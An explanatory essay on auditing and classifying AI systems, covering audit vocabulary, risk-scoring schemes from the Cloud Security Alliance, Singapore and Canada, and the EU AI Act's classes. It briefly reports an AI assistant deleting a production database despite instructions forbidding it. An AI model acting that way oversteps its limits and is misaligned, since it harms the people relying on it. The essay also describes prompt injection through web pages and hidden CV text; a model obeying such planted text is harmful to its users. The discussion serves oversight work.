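# Auditing and classifying AI systems: standards, criteria and who does the audit

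## What an AI audit is and what has to be decided about it

In an AI audit, someone who did not build an AI system checks it, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants have long audited company books, and laboratories have long tested consumer products. The case for auditing AI starts from how little outsiders can see. A job applicant cannot know why a program ranked her low, and a firm that buys an AI model knows little about how the developer tested it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They argue that the public needs someone who is allowed to examine the confidential material and whose conclusions it has reason to believe.

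An employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants from their CVs and application forms, and recruiters read from the top of the list. Another company uses a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, as an agent. An agent acts through software as well as answering questions, and this one can open, edit and delete the company's files. Both systems plausibly deserve an audit, but for different reasons, and an audit scheme designed around one can easily miss the other.

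### Audits, evaluations and certificates

Writers on AI often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen points out in *Assessing AI* (2025). *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) gives more stable definitions. It is the vocabulary that two international standards bodies wrote for checks on products, processes and organisations of every kind.

An evaluation is one or more tests of what a system does, such as running a thousand old applications through the hiring tool and counting how many women reach the top hundred. The result is a number, with no judgment of whether it is acceptable. An audit compares such numbers, along with documents and interviews, against requirements set beforehand. According to ISO/IEC, the requirements come first because an auditor needs them to know what information to collect. Much of the work is verification, or confirming that a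 particular claim is true. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer's figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

An audit may lead to certification. ISO/IEC use this word only for a third party's statement that something meets its requirements, such as a certificate that an independent body issues for the hiring tool. If the maker issues the statement, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is an authority's statement that the body doing the checking is itself competent and impartial.

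In the same vocabulary, conformity assessment covers all of these activities. In AI policy, the phrase usually refers more narrowly to the European Union's procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. For instance, a maker of hiring tools might have to show that it keeps sufficient technical records and runs a system for managing risk. Bogen notes that such a check is mainly about whether the required practices exist.

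### First, second and third parties

In a first-party check, the provider examines its own product, as when the hiring tool's developers test it before release. In a second-party check, the customer examines the product. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of a public agency that has a system tested for bias as a condition of buying it, and connects this to legislative proposals on facial recognition. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and its customers, such as a testing laboratory with no stake in either.

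Sources differ on how to classify an outside firm that the audited company pays. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls such a firm an "external auditor" and reserves "third party" for those the company did not hire, including regulators and journalists. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a paid firm can count as a third party if it is free of the company's control, but an outside consultant who works on the company's behalf and under its control is making a first-party check. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent the interests of users.

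So you can infer less about an audit's independence from the label "third-party audit" than it seems. Bogen offers a more informative measure, which is how much control the company has over which systems the auditor examines, what questions the auditor may ask, and how much of the answer becomes public.

### Sorting the systems

An audit scheme first has to sort systems into classes, because no one proposes auditing every simple program, such as a spreadsheet macro. There are three main ways to sort them.

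Sorting by use means classifying a system by the decision it helps to make. The hiring tool belongs in a high class because jobs matter to people, however simple its software. This method works less well for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The same model can suggest a cake recipe and screen tenants.

Sorting by capability classifies a system by what it could do, whoever uses it. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Laws usually use training compute as a proxy for capability, since a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. Brundage and colleagues prefer to measure capability itself because it bears more directly on risk, but neither measure would pick out the hiring tool.

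The third method is to sort AI systems by system data access, meaning the data, tools and other systems they can read or change. An agent that reads one calendar and an agent that can rewrite the payroll may run on the same model, but their mistakes will differ greatly in how much harm they do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, which holds the live data of a working service, despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant could not have done this without write access to the database. This method is difficult for regulators to apply because the customer often grants the access, long after the developer has finished testing.

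"Data access" can also mean auditor access, which is what the auditor may see and test. An AI agent may have very wide access to a company's files while its auditor has almost no access to the agent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides auditor access into access to the model, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model queries and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system, including the internal signals and the ability to train the model further.

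### Reliability, safety and social impact

A system is reliable if it consistently works as its maker claims, which a single accuracy score cannot show. Rabanser and colleagues split reliability into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm that failures do. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, compute (2*p* − 1)² from its success rate *p*, and average the result over all tasks. Suppose one agent always completes the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, while a second agent completes every task nine times in ten. Both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.64. An employer can give the task the first agent fails to a person, but this doesn't work for the second agent because nobody knows which run will fail.

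Auditors therefore need to test reliability by repeating tasks and varying the conditions. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made the software tools fail at random. Accuracy rose a good deal between the older and newer models, but reliability rose only slightly. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many still performed inconsistently when the request was reworded. The study covers only two sets of tasks and no models from late 2026, but an auditor can apply its method directly. An auditor of the hiring tool could submit the same CV twice, then again with its sections in a different order, and compare the ranks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that for agents the record should cover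 every step taken, since an agent can reach a correct result in a dangerous way.

A safety audit examines whether a system can cause serious harm, through misuse or malfunction. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" more narrowly, to mean the severity of accidents during legitimate work, excluding deliberate attacks. The auditor looks for the worst case, and averages are of little help because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time can still cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. The evidence comes partly from trying hard to draw out dangerous abilities, such as help with a cyberattack, ideally from a version of the model without its usual refusals. Charnock and colleagues warn about false negatives, where the evaluator fails to find an ability that exists. Limited access and short deadlines make these more likely, so a clean result after a few days of black-box queries is weak evidence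 of safety.

Testing a model does not cover every risk. A thief can steal a model that was never on sale, and a company can ignore its own rules about when to stop a release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine information security and how a company makes safety decisions as well, which requires internal records and interviews with staff.

Social impact asks what a system does to groups of people and to society. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, work with seven dimensions that an evaluator can study in a model before anyone puts it to a particular use:

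- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content

Wider effects, such as growing inequality or loss of trust, depend on how people deploy the system, and no test of the model alone will reveal them.

For the hiring tool, the central evidence is outcomes by group. If the tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, women's rate is 70% of men's, below the 80% threshold that Bogen describes as the usual first test in American employment cases. Other evidence is available only to the developer, because outsiders can't work out from a model's answers how much electricity its training took or what its data labellers earned. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 developers' release reports and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties, for detail on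 a scale from 0 to 3. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the later sources 2.64. This probably overstates the difference, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for work on each dimension, whereas developers scored zero on any dimension their reports left out. The scores also measure how fully a source reports its tests, not how good the tests are. Even so, only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour.

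A system can pass on one criterion and fail on another. A hiring tool that marks down the same group every time is consistent but unfair. An agent that follows every instruction correctly can still fail on safety, because it will also help someone commit a crime.

### Five questions for any scheme

Once a government or an industry has decided that it wants audits, it still has to settle five things:

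1. What triggers an audit?
2. What does the auditor check, and against which criteria?
3. What may the auditor see?
4. Who picks the auditor, and who pays?
5. What follows from a failure?

Under an early American proposal, companies would test and certify their own AI systems. In July 2023 Axios (2023) reported on the proposal, a draft bill from Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican. The draft classed AI as "critical high-impact" in areas such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure and criminal justice, and as "high-impact" in areas such as housing, employment and credit. Thune's office preferred self-certification to government licences, which it expected to create bottlenecks. In November Thune and colleagues from both parties introduced a version of the bill as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*.

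Under the amended text that a Senate committee reported in December 2024, a system's use triggers the requirements, and the Commerce Department writes the testing standards for the most critical class. Outside auditors get no routine access, and companies may withhold trade secrets even from the department. Companies certify their own compliance (a "declaration" in ISO/IEC's terms), so nobody picks or pays an auditor. After a failure, the department orders a remedy. If the remedy falls short, the department can fine the company up to $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever is greater. It can bar a company from deploying a system only after an intentional violation.

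The hiring tool would have fallen into the lesser, high-impact class. The agent with access to the company's files would not have been covered unless somebody used it for one of the listed purposes. The bill never became law. As introduced, it called for a study of whether federal agencies should restrict AI systems according to their capabilities and give them only the data they need, but it would not have imposed such restrictions on companies.

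In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the same Commerce Department, urged federal agencies to require independent audits of high-risk systems. Its *Recommendations* (2024) said that auditors should at least be able to test a company's claims about a system's fitness for purpose, performance, processes and controls. According to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), some public commenters were tired of self-regulation in technology, while others feared box-ticking and "audit-washing", the use of weak audits to make a system look better than it is. NTIA also conceded that "high risk" is hard to define apart from a particular use, and that the audit industry might not yet be mature enough to cover every high-risk system. It therefore suggested delaying some requirements, though it expected the requirements to help the industry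 grow. The European Union and some American states have since adopted binding laws.

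## Rating a system by what it can do and what data it can reach

The organisation that puts an AI system to work usually knows best which folders, databases and email accounts the system can reach. Three schemes use this knowledge by having the organisation rate its own system. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, published a scoring formula for companies in November 2025. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, issued guidance on AI agents in January 2026. Canada's scheme dates from 2019 and is the only compulsory one. It requires federal departments to complete a scored questionnaire before they launch a system that makes or supports decisions about people.

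### One model, two jobs

Suppose a company gives the same model two jobs. In one, it reads public web pages and drafts summaries for an employee to check. In the other, it also reads payroll records and sends email from a company account. A bad summary wastes a few minutes, but in the second job the model could email everyone's salary to a stranger.

An attacker could make this happen on purpose by putting text on a web page that the agent mistakes for instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the agent reads only public pages, an attacker who takes control of it finds nothing worth stealing. If it reads payroll but can't go online or send email, the attacker has no easy way to get in or to get the data out. The danger comes from having all three permissions at once, so rating each one separately would miss most of it.

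IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists access to outside systems as a factor in both the severity and the likelihood of a failure. Access can make a failure worse because an agent that sends data to other companies' services can leak it or overwhelm those services with requests. It can also make a failure more likely, because an agent that reads untrusted material is easier to attack.

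The other factors that make a failure worse are:

- a field of work that tolerates few errors, such as payments
- access to sensitive data, such as customers' personal details
- the power to write to a system as well as read from it, and a wide choice of tools
- actions that are hard to reverse

An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, for example, but it can't take back an email to someone outside the company. Failures become more likely as tasks get more complex and agents get more freedom to plan their own steps. In May 2026 IMDA added that failure is also more likely in complicated systems of several agents and when vendors reveal little about how their agents work. It also warned that sensitive data is at greater risk if the agent keeps memory from one session to the next.

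IMDA doesn't assign numbers to these factors or set classes. Each organisation weighs the factors, limits the agent's permissions, and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. The May edition includes examples of companies that built their own classes. Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample biweekly. In the middle tier, about 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

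Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible, which is debatable. If an impostor obtains a new password and copies some files, a second reset won't undo the copying. A reviewer from outside the company might well have put these requests a tier higher, but the framework doesn't require an outside reviewer.

### Multiplying four scores

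The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) turns similar considerations into a number. The company scores four factors from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

- **Criticality:** how much the company depends on the system
- **Autonomy:** how far the system can act without human approval
- **Access permissions:** what it can read, write, execute or delegate
- **Impact radius:** the most harm that one failure could plausibly do

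It then multiplies the four scores, so totals run from 1 to 81. The web summariser would score 1 on everything and total 1. The payroll agent might score 2 for criticality, 2 for autonomy because it acts alone within set limits, and 3 for both permissions and impact, for a total of 36. If the company lets the agent draft emails but not send them, autonomy falls to 1, permissions fall to 2, and the total drops to 12.

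The Alliance sees this sensitivity as an advantage because it rewards companies for even modest restrictions. Multiplying the scores also captures some of the interaction between access and freedom to act. Raising the permissions score from 1 to 3 increases the total much more for an agent that acts alone than for one that only makes suggestions. Adding the four scores instead would give both the same increase.

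Despite the scheme's name, none of the four factors measures how capable the model is, and the score doesn't take training compute into account. A weak model and a strong one with the same permissions and freedom would get the same score, though the strong one could do more good or harm with them.

The total is supposed to place a system in a low, medium or high tier, which determines how many safeguards the company takes from the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The matrix had grown to 247 control objectives by June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). A low-risk system needs basic data protection, access controls and simple tests, and a periodic management review can replace a formal audit. A medium-risk system also needs logs of its behaviour, tests against deliberate attacks, and regular bias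 audits if it makes decisions that affect people, but outside assessment is voluntary. A high-risk system needs nearly every relevant control, including a way for people to override it, and an independent audit at least once a year.

But the Alliance never gives the total scores that separate the tiers. A company that scores its payroll agent at 36 has to decide for itself whether that is medium or high, and its decision determines whether it needs an annual independent audit.

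The scoring instructions also have errors. The text describes a five-point scale, but the scoring table has three points. The paper's example of a high-risk system is an agent that can change who has access to what in a company's live systems. It scores 3, 2, 3 and 3, and the paper gives the product as 48 instead of 54. No four whole numbers from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The same figure appears in the Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), a blog post from two weeks earlier. The slip is small, but a company that checks its arithmetic against the official example will find a mismatch.

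A deeper problem with multiplying the scores is that they are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distances between them. "High" is worse than "low", but nobody has shown that it is three times worse. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, a system that scores low, low, high, high gets 9, and one that scores medium, medium, medium, low gets 8. If they count as 1, 3 and 5, as someone might reasonably place them on a five-point scale, the first system gets 25 and the second 27. The choice of values changes which system is rated riskier, even though the systems and the judgments about them are the same.

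The factors also overlap. The company is meant to consider the permissions and autonomy it has granted when judging impact radius, so broad permissions can raise the total twice.

As a partial answer, the Alliance advises keeping the four separate scores and the reasons for each, noting that two products with the same total can carry quite different risks. This is good advice. A company that follows it can see that one system is risky because of what it can reach and another because the business can't run without it. But it also makes the total less useful, since the total was supposed to let managers compare unlike systems at a glance.

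The formula suits the file-editing agent from the previous section better than the hiring tool. The agent can delete things the company needs, so it scores high. The hiring tool only reads applications and makes recommendations. I could score it at 2 × 1 × 2 × 2, or 8, because criticality measures how much the company depends on the tool, while a biased ranking mainly harms applicants. The paper gives a CV-screening tool as an example of medium risk because staff can review its rejections, but later says that the scheme flags employment decisions as high risk.

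### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's rules focus on the people a system affects. They cover systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A federal department's hiring tool would plausibly be covered, but an agent that tidies the department's files probably would not, no matter how many files it could delete.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department has taken to reduce risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Data carries the most points, for matters such as whether the system uses personal information and how secret that information is. Suppose a department scores a system that helps decide who gets a benefit:

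| Risk area | Maximum | This system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **94** |

The raw score of 94 is 55.6% of the maximum. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76% up, so the system is at Level III.

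A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points deducts 15% from the raw score. It deducts nothing with 61 points (79.2%), but with 62 (80.5%) the score falls from 94 to 79.9, or 47.3% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II.

Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level II system may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level III also requires approval from the department's most senior official, and Level IV requires it from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. Level II requires neither approval.

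Someone outside the project must review any system rated Level II or higher. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at Levels II and III, and at least two, with independent reports, at Level IV. Reviewers first check the questionnaire answers against the evidence to confirm the level. They then examine data quality, fairness, privacy and security, with access to the model "where possible". The department picks the reviewers and may pay them, but reviewers must disclose payment as a possible conflict of interest. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch, and it can reject the recommendations if it explains why.

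This is a check on self-scoring, but some systems near the bottom of the scale can avoid it. A system with a raw score of 49, or 29% of the maximum, belongs at Level II and would get a reviewer. If the department claims enough mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 24.6%, which is Level I. Level I requires no peer review, so no reviewer has to check the answers that earned the deduction.

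The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of a machine-learning system for managing employment-insurance work. The system has a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which places it at Level I with no deduction. That level may well be right, but the public has only the department's answers to judge it by.

### When access changes

A rating describes a system on the day someone fills in the form. If an employee connects the payroll agent to a shared drive a month later, the score sheet will still show 36. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that integrations and autonomy tend to expand, and tells companies to score again when they adopt a product, when they renew the contract, and after any material change. Canadian departments must complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, then update it on a schedule and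 whenever the system's functions or scope change.

These rules work only if someone notices the change. IMDA recommends issuing every agent's identity and permissions from one central system, and making permissions expire after a set time or at the end of a session. It also advises against letting employees give an agent more access than they have themselves. IMDA concedes that current authorisation systems mostly assume fixed permissions, while agents may need permissions that change from task to task.

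### Scoring your own work

In all three schemes, the people who choose the score are also affected by it. The Alliance suggests that companies fast-track systems with low scores. In Canada, a department whose system scores low may not need a peer review or a person to make each final decision. Canada also tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it has the opposite effect for questions about risk, because a department that never looks into a problem gets a lower risk score than one that finds it.

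The online questionnaire makes it easy to see which answers matter. An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page invites departments to use the questionnaire as many times as they need. Repeated use can help a team find out early which safeguards to build, but a less conscientious team can also use it to find the answer that puts its score below a threshold.

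Defenders of self-scoring can fairly reply that the organisation has the facts, that an outside audit of every minor tool would be wasteful, and that a written score with reasons gives a later auditor something to test. Publication also adds some pressure, but it doesn't guarantee a full account. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the 409 entries in Canada's public register of federal AI systems, which is separate from the scores but also written by the departments themselves. The entries described the technology but systematically left out the human judgment, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run it. The researchers didn't check whether the entries were true, so the omissions they found aren't evidence of dishonesty.

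Even honest raters often disagree. For *Farsight* (2024), researchers collected 895 distinct harms that AI applications might cause and had three raters from a pool of seven score each one for likelihood and severity. The raters' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Raters did much better in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%, with a kappa of 0.58 or 0.73 depending on how heavily it penalised large disagreements. The study is small, and the paper treats the closeness of most scores as somewhat reassuring. But multiplying scores makes small differences much larger. If one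 assessor gives a system 2 on all four of the Alliance's factors and another gives it 3, they differ by only one level on each factor, but their multiplied scores are 16 and 81.

Neither study compared a company's rating of its own product with an outsider's, so neither can show how often companies skew their scores in their own favor. They do suggest that self-scoring is most trustworthy where there is evidence to inspect. The *Farsight* raters had to imagine harms, while the two security assessors had evidence to examine and disagreed most where a document described a safeguard but they could find no working example of it. An auditor can check a score for access permissions by comparing the score sheet with the payroll agent's actual permissions in the company's access-control system. Impact radius has no such record, so the auditor would have to question the company's reasoning instead.

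## The European Union's AI Act: classes set by use and by computing power

Under the schemes of Singapore, Canada and the Cloud Security Alliance, organisations rate their own AI systems. In the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, legislators did most of the classifying. The Act also applies to companies based outside the EU that sell AI in it, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

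The Act classifies AI systems by use and general-purpose models by capability. If a frontier model powers a hiring tool, both classifications apply. The toolmaker has duties because the tool affects people's jobs, and the model's developer has duties because the model is highly capable.

### Four classes of use

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes four classes:

| Class | Examples | Main consequence |
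|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use it |
| High-risk | Hiring tools, credit scoring, AI safety parts in medical devices | Conformity assessment before sale |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Companies must tell people they are dealing with AI, or label the content |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No specific duties |

A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Annex I lists EU product laws, which cover goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. AI used as a safety component of such a product is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party check.

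Some systems in the Annex III areas can be exempt from the high-risk class. Under Article 6, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) can decide for itself that its system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. It must record its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasons to any national authority that asks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, keeping these duties but simplifying the registration.

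The hiring tool probably couldn't use this exception, because it isn't open to systems that profile people. Having a recruiter make the final choice wouldn't help either. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the test in the Commission's draft guidance is how much a system actually influences the decision.

The file-editing agent falls outside the high-risk class, much as it would in Canada, unless the company uses it for one of the listed purposes.

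### Conformity assessment, step by step

Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system must achieve. For the hiring tool, the main requirements would be:

- data governance: the training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must look for biases in them and correct them
- accuracy and robustness: the tool must perform consistently, and its instructions must state how accurate it is
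- cybersecurity: the tool must resist manipulation, such as hidden text in a CV that tells the model to rank it first
- human oversight: a recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, overrule its ranking and switch it off

The provider also needs a risk-management process, automatic logs and detailed technical documentation. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a minimum score, and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements that the standard covers.

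People often assume that an outside auditor must approve every high-risk system. In fact, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, Article 43 has the provider assess itself:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares the technical documentation with the requirements for high-risk systems.
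3. It checks that the way it built the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark used on other European products, and registers the system.

This is a first-party check, much like the self-certification in Senator Thune's bill.

Biometric systems, such as software that identifies faces, are the exception. The provider may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own specifications where standards are missing. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments.

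Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law, which often involves a notified body. The Digital Omnibus makes explicit that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

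According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited the role of professional certifiers at first because they knew product safety but had little experience with AI in areas like hiring. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend notified-body checks to the other seven areas later, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

Until then, a rejected applicant depends on the provider's own judgment of whether its data were "sufficiently representative". National market surveillance authorities provide the main outside check, after the system is sold. They can examine the documentation and data, order the provider to fix or withdraw the system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

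### What notified bodies can see, and who picks them

Each member state has a notifying authority that assesses would-be notified bodies and monitors those it approves. A notified body must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it can't sell consultancy services that would compromise its judgment.

Under Annex VII, which governs these assessments, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must run its own. Its grey-box access can become close to white-box access, because it can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have failed and it has given reasons for the request.

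If the system fails, the notified body refuses a certificate and explains why. The provider can't sell the system until it fixes the problem. If the system passes, the certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and five for products. The notified body also periodically audits the provider's quality management system.

Usually the provider chooses and pays the notified body. The Digital Omnibus changes this for systems that the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose AI, supervises directly. Most of these are either built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model or integrated into a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission assigns a notified body and can dismiss it for poor work. The provider still pays the notified body directly but can no longer look for a lenient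 one. Few systems outside the product laws need a notified body, so the change will mostly affect biometrics.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

A provider can't know exactly how every customer will use its system, so Article 27 requires some deployers (the organisations that use a system) to assess its effects on people before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

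The deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must set out the harms those people might suffer, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

This assessment is the Act's main check on social impact. A city government that uses the hiring tool must do one, but a private employer that uses the same tool on the same kind of applicants usually doesn't have to.

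The assessment also has no pass mark and no outside reviewer, whereas Canada requires peer review for systems at Level II and above. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to measure outcomes by group, so a deployer could fill in the form with general statements about fairness. The Digital Omnibus has reduced the paperwork by letting deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessments that other EU law already requires. The AI Office must also write a template questionnaire for them, including an automated tool.

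### When a model poses "systemic risk"

A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The model's provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

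A stricter class covers models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP; some American state laws use a threshold of 10²⁶. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the risks the Commission has in mind, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

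The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in this class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
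- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on tests of capability, including how autonomously the model can work and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another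 six months before asking again.

### Is training compute a good proxy?

The strongest argument for compute is that a developer can calculate it before training even starts. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

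6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model will be above the threshold, and both the developer and the Commission can prepare for that. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would use 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The compute figure is also hard to lower by accident or through careless testing, and a regulator can check it against the developer's hardware records.

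But developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its developer. By the same rule, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a third of the European threshold, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the model performed about as well as leading models of the time. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because as computing gets cheaper, more developers will pass 10²⁵ FLOP with models that are well behind the best.

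Inference-time computing, the work a model does while answering, can improve results without adding to the training total. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it write a hundred answers and pick the best one. The Act's recitals count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, but not the extra computing that a customer pays for after release.

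The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, which would help it account for gains in efficiency. But changing the threshold won't account for inference-time computing, because the same trained model can be weak or strong depending on how much computing it uses when it runs.

The main alternative is to classify models by tested capability, which Brundage and colleagues prefer as a more direct measure. But this gives regulators less warning, because no one can test a model before it exists. Tests can also miss abilities, as Charnock and colleagues warn, and a developer that runs its own tests has a reason not to search thoroughly for results that would put it under stricter duties.

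It therefore seems sensible to use compute to decide who must test early, and test results to decide how strict the safeguards should be. The Act comes fairly close to this, since its legal standard is capability, compute only creates a presumption that a model meets that standard, and Annex XIII lets the Commission consider tests. Its weak point is that a small but very capable model doesn't trigger the presumption, so someone at the developer, the Commission or the scientific panel has to notice it.

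### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but not to hire outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. The two exceptions are when the model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process, and when the company searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that can't find an evaluator must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides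 whether the risks are acceptable.

The drafters had argued over this requirement for months. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (March 2025), Soder and Oueslati proposed making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for an assessor had failed. They pointed out that EU law already requires independent checks of syringes and boilers. They also argued that small European companies can't force a large AI developer to prove that its model is safe, so they would benefit from an independent assessment, which the developer can easily afford.

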